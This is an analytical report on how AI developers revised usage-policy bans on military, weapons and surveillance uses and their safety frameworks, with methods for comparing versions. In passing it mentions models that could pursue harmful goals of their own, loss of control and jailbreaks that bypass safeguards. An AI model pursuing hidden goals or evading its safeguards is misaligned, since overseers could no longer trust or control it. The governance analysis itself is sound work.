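A usage policy lists the specific uses a developer prohibits, so edits to it are easier to assess than edits to a mission statement. The two best-known edits to such bans concern military work. In January 2024 OpenAI dropped a ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policy, and in February 2025 Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons or for some kinds of surveillance. Google's promise was in its AI principles, which restrict the company, not its customers. Each company disclosed that it had rewritten the document but did not mention that it had removed a ban.

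### OpenAI, January 2024

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" in its usage policy and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples. In the new version, OpenAI told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, and no longer mentioned the military.

The Intercept reported the deletion two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Most people had missed the edit until then, according to Palazzolo in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*. The Intercept's reporters had asked OpenAI in 2023 whether it would enforce the ban, and the company would not say.

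OpenAI disclosed the rewrite in the changelog it keeps on the page, but did not mention the deletion. Gadget Blog's *OpenAI’s policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* quotes the entry, in which OpenAI said it had updated the policy "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". A reader of that entry would expect the same rules in clearer wording.

The effect is clearest for particular uses:

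| Use of OpenAI's models | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a weapon | banned | banned |
| Helping an army to injure people or destroy property | banned | banned |
| Planning an army's supply routes | banned as military use | no ban that clearly applies |
| Processing an army's purchase orders | banned as military use | no ban that clearly applies |
| Protecting software for the Pentagon | probably banned | no ban that clearly applies |

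Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI, predicted something close to the third row. She told The Intercept that the change from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as it did not develop weapons, narrowly defined.

OpenAI's explanation changed over a few days. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. He declined to say whether the new ban on harm covered all military use, but said nobody, including the military, could use the models to develop weapons or injure people. In a later email, which The Intercept added to its article in a note dated 16 January, he said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work. His example was a project on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Army Technology quotes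 the company as saying it was "not clear" whether the old policy on "military" use would have allowed such work.

This explanation has some merit, because the old policy listed military use as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm, and protecting open-source software carries little such risk. But OpenAI could have resolved the doubt by adding an exception for defensive cybersecurity. Deleting the phrase instead lifted the ban on logistics, intelligence analysis and all other military work short of using weapons. The second explanation also casts doubt on the changelog, because if OpenAI changed the policy partly so that it could discuss defence work, it was doing more than making the text clearer.

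In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons maker, to improve anti-drone systems. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in early 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The old ban would have ruled out most of this work on any ordinary reading. The Anduril partnership is hard to reconcile even with the new text, since a system that shoots down drones is arguably a weapon, though OpenAI said the work complied with its policy.

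### Google, February 2025

Google wrote its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles included a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue", with four items:

1. technologies likely to cause overall harm;
2. weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people;
3. surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
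4. technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

Google's old pledge never ruled out military work in general. When Google published it, the company said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. News reports that Google lifted a ban on military AI in 2025 therefore overstate the pledge.

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the principles with a shorter set that has no list of refusals. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) quotes the section that replaced the list, on "responsible development and deployment". Google promises there to use "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with principles of international law and human rights, among other aims.

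The fourth item therefore survives in a weaker form, as an aim rather than a refusal. So does part of the first, because Google still says it will weigh benefits against risks. Nothing replaced the items on weapons and surveillance. Google still had rules for customers of its AI products and a safety framework covering some extreme risks, but neither committed it to refusing to build conventional weapons.

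The accompanying blog post, by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the senior Google executive James Manyika, had a section called "Updating AI Principles". They did not highlight the removal, as Bicheno (2025) noted, or say that Google had dropped the list. They justified the change by writing that the technology had evolved since 2018 and that democracies should lead in AI. According to a copy of The Verge's report on thevergenews.pages.dev, they also called on companies and governments to create AI that "supports national security".

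Bloomberg was the first to spot that Google had removed its weapons pledge, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* (Werdmuller, 2025). Bloomberg's article, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025), relied on screenshots of the old passage. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) established that the list containing the pledge was still there on 30 January, so the edit can be dated to within about five days even without the date Google gave.

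When Bloomberg and the news agency AFP asked Google about the list's removal, the company referred both to the blog post. AFP's report, published by Daily Sabah as *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025), notes that the post did not mention the old promises.

Some staff objected publicly, including Parul Koul, a Google engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, who told Wired that Google had dropped the commitment without consulting employees or the public. Later that month, according to CNBC, Kent Walker, the company's head of global affairs, told a staff meeting that some of the strict bans no longer suited the more nuanced discussions Google was having. Walker's answer was franker than the blog post because he conceded that Google had deliberately removed bans.

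Accounts differ on whether the change was silent. SiliconANGLE called it quiet, while the privacy group EPIC wrote in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had "announced an overhaul". Both descriptions are fair, since Google announced the new principles but not that it had removed the list. Google disclosed more than OpenAI had, because a careful reader of its blog post could at least have guessed the direction of the change.

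### Anthropic's weapons clause

Anthropic has never had a general ban on military use. Its usage policy does ban weapons work, and that clause has become much longer. The current policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, is the fifth version, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026).

The June 2024 version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* did not allow customers to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute" weapons or other systems designed to harm people.

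ConductAtlas' *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development* preserves the 68 words on weapons in the September 2025 version. Anthropic added bans on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, high-yield explosives, methods of delivering weapons, and evading controls to obtain them. But it removed "market" and "distribute" from the main rule, which now read "produce, modify, design, or illegally acquire".

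A licensed gun dealer who used Claude to write advertisements would have broken the shorter 2024 rule but not the 2025 clause. The heading of the 2024 section referred to "illegal or highly regulated" weapons, and guns are highly regulated in most countries, so the heading did not exempt the dealer, even if Anthropic had only ever cared about illicit trade. The change is small, and Anthropic may have had good reasons for it.

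Anthropic announced that revision a month ahead in *Usage policy update* (2025). The post, which summarizes "some of the changes", covers cybersecurity, political content, law enforcement and consumer products but does not mention weapons. The Verge's *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* compared the two policies and pointed out the omission, but presented the new weapons clause as an expansion. That description is accurate for most of the clause, and plausible because the clause had tripled in length.

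In November 2026 the clause grew again, to 158 words. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now bans software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", and mounting weapons on drones or other vehicles. It also bans selling or transferring weapons, but only when this is illegal, so the gun dealer can still advertise. One change in wording may have narrowed the ban. "Systems designed to cause harm to or loss of human life" became systems "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force". A loudspeaker built to disperse crowds by causing pain fits the old wording better than the new, though Anthropic could still treat it as a weapon.

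Anthropic gave better notice this time. It published the new policy on 8 October, five weeks before the policy took effect. The accompanying summary, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), lists weapons development among the new patterns of misuse behind the revision. 凤凰网's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese article based on The Verge's coverage, reports that Anthropic had found several attempts to use Claude for weapons guidance or control software. Anthropic also promises to email customers when it updates the policy, and it links each version to the previous one.

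### Anthropic's rules on police and surveillance

In the same August 2025 post, Anthropic said that its rewritten rules on law enforcement did "not change what is allowed or prohibited". Comparing the policies of June 2024 and November 2026 shows changes in both directions:

| Subject | June 2024 | November 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police use | all official use banned, except back-office work and searches for missing persons | banned if it violates or impairs people's rights, or appears elsewhere on the list | permits more |
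| Decisions in criminal justice | Claude may not make them | Claude may not make or suggest them, including whom to investigate or arrest | bans more |
| Tracking people without consent | location, emotional state, communication | also property, biometrics, online activity, associations and stored data | mostly bans more |
| Scoring people for trustworthiness | banned | banned "without notification or their consent" | permits more |
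| Recognising emotions | banned | banned, except for medical or safety reasons | permits more |
| Managing a battlefield | banned as a form of tracking | banned as a form of tracking | unchanged |

The change in the first row matters most because police may now do anything that is not on the list of bans, whereas in 2024 they were limited to uses listed as exceptions. For example, Anthropic now explicitly allows legal research by police and courts, which in 2024 would have been allowed only if it counted as back-office work.

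Read literally, the "or" in the fourth row's "notification or their consent" lets a company score people's trustworthiness without their consent as long as it notifies them, though Anthropic may have meant to require both.

Anthropic revised the policy twice between these versions, so the table does not show when it made each change. Its post shows that it replaced the general ban on police use in September 2025. Anthropic may have believed the new rule matched how it had been enforcing the old one. If so, its practice stayed the same, but its published promise still became narrower.

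### Changes that a diff would miss

A developer can also narrow a ban through an exception, without editing the ban itself. Anthropic's policy lets the company adjust its restrictions in contracts with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the safeguards adequate. The same sentence was already in the June 2024 policy, though 凤凰网 listed it among the rules in the 2026 revision, which could make it look new.

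The exception matters because most military use happens under government contracts. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026). In its statement on the dispute, Anthropic called partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy", but its public policy bans every customer from designing any weapon. The two positions are compatible only because the contracts can differ from the public policy, so a reader of the policy would overestimate what Anthropic refuses to do for governments.

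ConductAtlas filed the designation as a modification of Anthropic's usage policy, although Anthropic had not edited the policy. In its machine-written summary of the November revision, ConductAtlas reports that the policy "now explicitly prohibits weapons development", but the policy had done so for years, as ConductAtlas' own record from March 2026 shows.

Meta's policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, banned military and warfare uses. In November 2024, Meta made an exception in a separate announcement, allowing American national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama. In 2025 it extended the exception to several allied countries.

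OpenAI has since put some restrictions on this subject back into its policy. In October 2025 it merged the policies for all its products into one and noted the merger in a changelog. The merged policy bans developing, procuring or using weapons, and bars national security and intelligence work that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved. OpenAI's policy barred military customers before 2024, but the company now decides case by case, and outsiders usually learn of a decision only when someone announces a contract.

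xAI had less to remove. Its 2025 policy banned biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction but not military use in general, so it could accept a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million that July without editing anything.

### Comparing uses instead of words

Replacing a general ban with a list of narrower ones can permit more while making the policy longer. Searching for key words is no protection. "Weapons" appears in both versions of OpenAI's policy, and Anthropic's weapons clause went from one use of the word to eleven. It is safer to compare what each version bans:

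1. Write down specific uses that the old text banned, including those that only its general words covered. Ordinary work by a sensitive customer, such as an army's payroll or a gun maker's advertising, is a good place to start.
2. Look for each use in the new text. If no rule clearly covers it, the developer has stopped promising to refuse it, whatever else it has added.
3. Check every qualifier in the new rules. "Illegally", "without consent" and "except for safety reasons" each release some uses.
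4. Repeat the exercise in reverse, listing what only the new text bans, so that the report gives the developer credit for real additions.
5. Read the developer's announcements and any clause on government contracts for exceptions.
6. Ask the developer about two or three of the released uses by name. Felix could answer a general question about military use by repeating the ban on weapons. A question about an army's supply routes would have been harder to deflect.

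## Checking a revised safety framework against the developer's own summary

Comparing the uses that each version bans works for a usage policy because the policy mostly restricts what customers may do. A safety framework describes what the developer itself will do, such as testing a model before release, so a reader needs to compare obligations instead. Developers normally publish a new framework openly, with a changelog or a shorter summary that may leave out some of the changes.

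### Comparing obligations

1. Collect both versions in full, with footnotes and appendices, and every summary of the changes. A developer may publish several, such as a changelog inside the document, a note on its website and an announcement.
2. Split each version into obligations, meaning statements that the developer will or will not do something. One sentence can contain two.
3. For each obligation, write down who must act, what triggers the duty, the deadline, the scope (which models, risks or people it covers) and the verb.
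4. Look for the same obligation in the new version and mark it as kept, weakened, strengthened, moved or gone. Then list the obligations that only the new version contains.
5. Search the developer's other documents for anything that seems to be gone.
6. Check which of the changes appear in each summary.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a good one to practise on because the company keeps old versions online. Until 2026, the policy was built around sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and ASL-4 was for even more dangerous models.

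In version 2.1, for example, Anthropic says that if a model requires ASL-3 security that is not yet in place, the company will not train models of comparable or greater capability. Anthropic's duty begins when a model requires ASL-3 security that the company lacks, lasts until that security is in place, and covers training any model at least as capable. Changing "will not" to "aim not to" would weaken the commitment even if everything else stayed the same.

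The table below compares five provisions in version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) with their counterparts in version 2.1 (2025).

| October 2024 | March 2025 | Mark | In the changelog? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Anthropic cannot show that it meets ASL-3, it will restrict deployment and further scaling | the same | kept | nothing to report |
| AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress requires at least ASL-3 security | requires at least ASL-4 security | strengthened | only as "additional detail" |
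| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job requires ASL-3 security, and Anthropic expects to need more | requires ASL-3 security | weakened | only as "additional detail" |
| Anthropic will update its list of dangerous capabilities once a model can do coding tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours | it will reconsider the list whenever it upgrades its safeguards | moved to another trigger | the new trigger, not the old one |
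| (no such obligation) | Anthropic will describe the safeguards for each danger threshold before it trains or deploys a model that reaches it | new | no |

The second and third rows come from a single edit. Anthropic split one threshold for AI research into two, raising the minimum security for the higher threshold and removing an expectation of stronger security for the lower one. It also made a promise about the lower threshold firmer. Anthropic had "expected" to need a written case that a model at that threshold was not pursuing harmful goals of its own, and now it "will" write one. Less than a year later, in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its version history page that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out confidently that its newest model had reached the lower threshold.

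Omissions don't always favour the developer. The last row shows that Anthropic took on a new duty with a clear deadline but did not mention it in the changelog.

### The promise to define ASL-4

In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic undertook to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". This was meant to stop the company from building a dangerous model before it had worked out what would count as the next level of danger. The promise changed twice:

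| | September 2023 | October 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic must do | define the capabilities that require ASL-4, and tests that give warning of them | add the capabilities that require ASL-4 to the policy, and test the model against them | add any capabilities for which the upgraded safeguards would be insufficient, and test the model against them |
| Deadline | before training an ASL-3 model | before deploying an ASL-3 model | before deploying an ASL-3 model |
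| Change in the PDF's changelog? | first version | no | yes |
| Change on the version history page? | first version | no | no |

In the March 2025 changelog at the end of the PDF, Anthropic disclosed that it would no longer promise to work out "ASL-N+1 evaluations" before its models reached level N, saying that dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into discrete levels. A reader searching that entry for "ASL-4" would have missed the change, because Anthropic used the general formula. On the version history page, Anthropic called the same revision "minor updates" and listed three additions. The third was the new commitment to reconsider the list of capabilities, but Anthropic did not mention there the commitment that this one replaced.

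Anthropic had made most of this change five months earlier, in October 2024, when it moved the deadline from training to deployment and dropped the promise of warning tests. The changelog for that version has eleven headed entries on "the most notable changes", and none of them mentions the ASL-4 promise. In the closest entry, Anthropic says it will no longer rely on tests specified in advance. An expert could have worked out from this that the warning tests were gone, but not that the deadline had moved.

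The October 2024 edit was therefore silent, even though it was part of an announced revision. Anthropic disclosed the March 2025 edit in the document itself, so that edit was not silent, but anyone who read only the website would have missed it.

The loss became widely known on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards, and a journalist asked where ASL-4 was defined. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision and the old versions on the company's website. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, because the board has to approve changes. The company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

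That last point is correct. Version 2.1 has two such thresholds, one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme and one for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress. But Anthropic had not said what ASL-4 safeguards would consist of, beyond security against state-level thieves, and planned to "add more information" later. It had also not published the test results that would show a model had reached ASL-4, so outsiders had no agreed way to tell whether Claude Opus 4 was near ASL-4. The spokesperson correctly dated the change in the promise to October 2024, but readers could not have learned of it from that revision's changelog.

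### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which protects a model's weights from theft. Both versions list "internal employees" among the threats the standard covers, but Anthropic changed the footnote to that phrase.

In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to deal with "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 14 May 2025, covers only "basic" insider risk and excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". The footnote then defines "sophisticated" by what an employee can reach, not by how skilled the employee is:

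| Insider | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with no access to systems that process model weights | covered | covered |
| Employee who can request temporary access to those systems | covered | excluded |
| Employee with permanent access to those systems | covered | excluded |
| Unskilled employee working for a foreign government | covered | excluded |
| Highly skilled employee working for a foreign government | excluded | excluded |

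The standard therefore no longer covers the employees best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic disclosed the exclusion in both places. On the version history page, it called the edit "a minor revision, amending a footnote" and quoted the old exclusion. In the changelog, it also explained that it was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, which it thought was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model.

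The first part of this argument is reasonable. The second is weaker, because one thief who posts the weights online would give everyone an unguarded copy. Neither summary includes the definition of "sophisticated", which determines how large the exclusion is. A reader of the changelog would probably picture a spy or an expert hacker and not realize that the term also covers an engineer who is allowed to request an afternoon's access.

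The timing is suspicious but has an innocent explanation. The standard was about to apply to a real model for the first time, which is when staff would find out which parts they could not show they met. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have failed the old test, partly because "most insider risk" was so vague. A company can change a standard it finds unworkable, but calling the change minor a week before relying on it gives readers reason to ask whether the company made it to avoid failing the old test.

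### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI published a beta version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as bringing "a sharper focus", "stronger requirements" and clearer guidance for staff. Two changes have received the most attention, one that OpenAI left off its list of changes and one that it disclosed.

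The omitted change concerns fine-tuned models. In the beta version, OpenAI promised to run its danger tests on both the base model and models it had fine-tuned for the misuse in question. Testing fine-tuned models gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could achieve, because extra training on a subject such as virology can bring out skills that ordinary prompts don't. In the 2025 version, OpenAI matches its testing to the access it expects attackers to have, and gives the release of a model's weights as an example of when to fine-tune.

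The revision kept the verb and the actor but narrowed the scope from every model under evaluation to models that attackers could fine-tune themselves. OpenAI released the weights of few models at the time, so the change might have exempted most of its models. It also let customers fine-tune some models through a paid service, and the new wording does not make clear whether that access would trigger the test.

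Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who noticed the change, accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were necessary, but he thought OpenAI should have said clearly that it was backing away from them. The revised framework keeps part of the old test's purpose by calling for tests of a model variant that rarely refuses requests. These tests cover attackers who get past the safeguards but not those who teach the model something new.

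OpenAI was open about the second change, which removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. Under the beta version, OpenAI rated each model on its ability to manipulate people, as well as on hacking, weapons and autonomy. The three tracked categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) do not include persuasion. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it would handle this risk through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying and by watching for violations after release.

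The right mark for this is "moved", but the obligation also became weaker. OpenAI used to have to test for the danger before releasing a model. Now customers have to obey a rule, and OpenAI looks for violations afterwards. The scope also shrank. The new rule is about campaigns and lobbying, so it doesn't cover a fraudster's use of a persuasive model, although other rules may.

Manipulation later reappeared in a different document. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation". The new framework has risk tiers for four dangers, including "harmful manipulation". Someone who compared only successive versions of the Preparedness Framework would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's published frameworks still omitted manipulation.

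Fortune reported another apparent retreat by comparing two OpenAI risk ratings that measure different things. OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium risk", and now it would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The limit in the beta version applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while "High" in the 2025 version describes what a model can do before safeguards. The same model, with identical protections, could therefore be "medium" under the old system and "High" under the new one.

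Whether OpenAI lowered its standard therefore depends on how much the safeguards have to achieve. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible and praised its coverage of misaligned models inside the company. But it noted that the sections on safeguards rarely state a level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

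Another public change did weaken OpenAI's framework. Fortune reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The beta version had no such exception.

### Version 3.0, an openly announced retreat

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its whole policy and dropped its pledge to pause. It published a long announcement the same day (Anthropic, 2026). The Wall Street Journal's headline was "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments", so almost anyone who followed the subject would have known about the change.

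Under the old pledge in version 2.1, Anthropic would stop training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In that case, it would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 turns the exception into the general rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, contains the pledge in its present form. Anthropic now promises to delay development or deployment in only two situations, both of which involve a model capable of automating AI research:

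- Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

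If even one serious competitor is careless, neither promise applies. The trigger has also become harder to check, because outsiders could in principle see whether a safeguard was in place, but not whether Anthropic has "clear evidence" about its rivals' plans.

Anthropic states the change plainly in the policy's introduction. It says the old policy committed the company to reducing risk "without regard to" what other developers did. It now says it "cannot commit" to following its recommendations for the industry unilaterally, because if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would determine the pace of development.

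Yet the short summaries of this version are the least informative of all. The changelog entry calls the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. The version history page links to Anthropic's reasons, but the only changes it describes are the addition of public safety goals and regular reports on the risks of the company's models. A program that collected only these summaries would record a rewrite and two additions but miss the largest retreat in the policy's history.

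Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the change, defended it by saying that nobody yet knew enough to choose binding commitments wisely. His colleague Sam Bowman wrote that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like".

Critics disagreed about how much credit a developer deserves for openness. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argues that it still broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The old policy always allowed for revision, so on a literal reading Anthropic broke no promise. But Mowshowitz also quotes an Anthropic employee, Evan Hubinger, telling a sceptic that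 the conditions for pausing were "very clear", and a reader of that exchange would not have expected Anthropic to remove them.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

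### Anthropic's four revisions since then

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and its changelog became more informative:

| Version | Date | Main changes in the changelog |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | clearer threshold for automated AI research; Anthropic may pause even when it has not promised to |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers |
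| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | new threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; new rules for reports between the regular ones |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | five listed changes, including who may read complete risk reports |

Anthropic's entry for version 3.4 is a good example because it lists a change that reduces scrutiny. Anthropic used to share its complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now shares them with at least 200 employees and gives the rest a minimally redacted version. Anthropic explains that some information is too sensitive for a growing company to circulate so widely.

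In the same version, Anthropic also decided that the threshold for automated AI research is not crossed when AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant because other sources of progress are slowing down. The changelog records this decision but doesn't mention that several other duties depend on the threshold. Both promises to delay and the automatic requirement for an outside review of a heavily redacted report apply only to models that cross it. Whenever a definition changes, the reader should find every obligation that uses the term and compare those again, even if their wording is identical.

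Anthropic has changed its promise about changelogs, and no changelog entry mentions the change. In version 2.1, the company said it would publish a revised policy "before any changes take effect" and record "any differences" from the previous text. In version 3.4, it promises to publish "prior to or on" the effective date and to record "the differences". Anthropic can now publish a revision on the day it takes effect, which may leave outsiders no time to object beforehand.

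Anthropic's older promise to record any difference also gives readers a standard for judging its summaries, which other developers haven't always offered. Having made that promise, the company can't easily defend an omission by saying that the change was minor. Omissions matter less when readers can see a full comparison, and by May 2026 Anthropic's website offered redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It had none for version 2.1, though one would have been easy to make and would have shown at a glance that the expectation about security had been weakened.

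### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The broadest comparison of the five American developers comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its index grades nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, and it reports that four of them had weakened or voided pledges to pause:

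| Developer | Grade for its safety framework | Overall grade | Retreat on pausing, according to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | replaced a pause of its own with one that depends on competitors |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | may adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions |
| Meta | C- | D+ | "backslided" on its pause commitments |
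| xAI | D | F | none reported |

All five developers published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Google DeepMind added coverage of manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. Meta wrote more about how it identifies risks and included provisions on losing control of a model. A fair comparison would mark these additions as new or strengthened.

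The reviewers also could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment independently of senior management. They found that Meta's framework gave the board no power over deployment decisions and did not disclose its thresholds. At xAI, no procedure connected a breached threshold to a decision about release, so the reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". This may be why xAI is not among the companies that retreated, since it had no firm duty to pause and therefore little to withdraw.

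The index's main findings give conclusions about Google DeepMind and Meta without showing the old and new clauses side by side. The evidence for each company is in grading sheets in an appendix. Anyone who wants to report that Google withdrew a particular promise should start with those sheets and then compare the old and new frameworks.

### How far to trust the index

Staff at the institute collected evidence for the index on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and whistleblowing. They used public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. xAI failed to reply for the first time since the series began. The index assesses safety frameworks with four indicators developed by SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates such frameworks. SaferAI also supplied evidence but no scores.

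Seven outside experts then assigned the grades: Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Robert Trager of Oxford, Sharon Li of Wisconsin, David Krueger of Montreal, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the campaign group Encode. Each graded only the areas that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades for each area and then averaged the areas. It kept individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the experts agreed on a B- or split between an A and a D.

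The best-known finding rests on fewer reviewers than the summary suggests. In its summary, the institute writes that reviewers call the weakened pause pledges a "moving goalpost" and argue that this has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In the detailed section on frameworks, the second phrase comes from one reviewer, who was writing only about Anthropic. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* then attributed both phrases to the whole panel, presenting one reviewer's criticism of Anthropic as the judgment of seven experts on four companies.

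The order of events is also a reason not to blame Anthropic for the whole trend. OpenAI added its exception for rivals in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0. Anthropic's footnote about lowering its safeguards is slightly older, but it left the rest of the pledge in place.

Some of the index's other statements need checking too. It gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in its tables but C+ in the text. It lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind among companies that had "previously banned military applications", although neither ever had a general ban. These errors do not affect the comparison of pause pledges, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's published texts support.

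Axios noted that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The index openly reflects these views in its advice that Anthropic "reverse" its retreat and that Google DeepMind reverse its "backsliding". A panel that thought unilateral pauses unwise might have counted the same edits as neutral or as honest corrections. It would still have had to agree that the pledges changed, because the documents show the changes.

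Mistral, a French developer that came last, objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave the choice of safety controls to customers. The objection is fair for some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral had no safety framework, since Meta also published weights and had one. The institute acknowledges that it relies on companies' disclosures and has to assume that official reports are true.

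None of the index's 37 indicators measures whether a company announced a change to its framework or left it out of a changelog. Anthropic received the highest framework grade after its most public retreat, and it could have received the same grade if it had not announced that retreat.

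## How to judge whether an edit withdrew a pledge

A diff shows which words a developer changed, but not whether the developer withdrew a pledge. A developer can still be bound by a pledge it has deleted, and it can free itself from one by changing only a few words. Six questions help to tell these cases apart.

### Six questions to ask about an edit

1. Does the pledge stand elsewhere? Search the developer's other documents and anything it signed with a government. The other copy has to promise at least as much, and the developer has to present it as current. An archived government page proves that a company made a promise, but not that it still accepts it.
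2. Did the pledge have its own end date or condition? If so, it may have expired, which would leave the developer nothing to withdraw. Conditions can also change between versions, as GovAI found with the exception to Anthropic's old pledge to pause. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version replaced this with the broader exception for less careful competitors. Anthropic dropped the pledge in 2026 without invoking the exception, so the pledge had not lapsed.
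3. Did the obligation change, or only the wording? Try to name one thing that the developer may do now and could not do before. If nobody can think of one, the edit probably changed only the wording.
4. Did conduct change? Compare the tests, reports and contracts from before and after the edit. A developer that drops a promise to test its models may go on testing them, but it can now stop without breaking its word. Unchanged conduct therefore doesn't show that the pledge survived, though it does make an accidental deletion more plausible.
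5. Was anyone told? Check whether the announcement or changelog mentions this particular change. Press reports are a poor guide here. According to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a new review found that leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. The review was probably the Future of Life Institute's index, which came out the same month. If so, "quietly" does not fit its best-known example, because Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy in a long public post.
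6. What did the developer do once asked? A repair or a public defence is evidence of what the developer intended, although by then it knows that people are watching.

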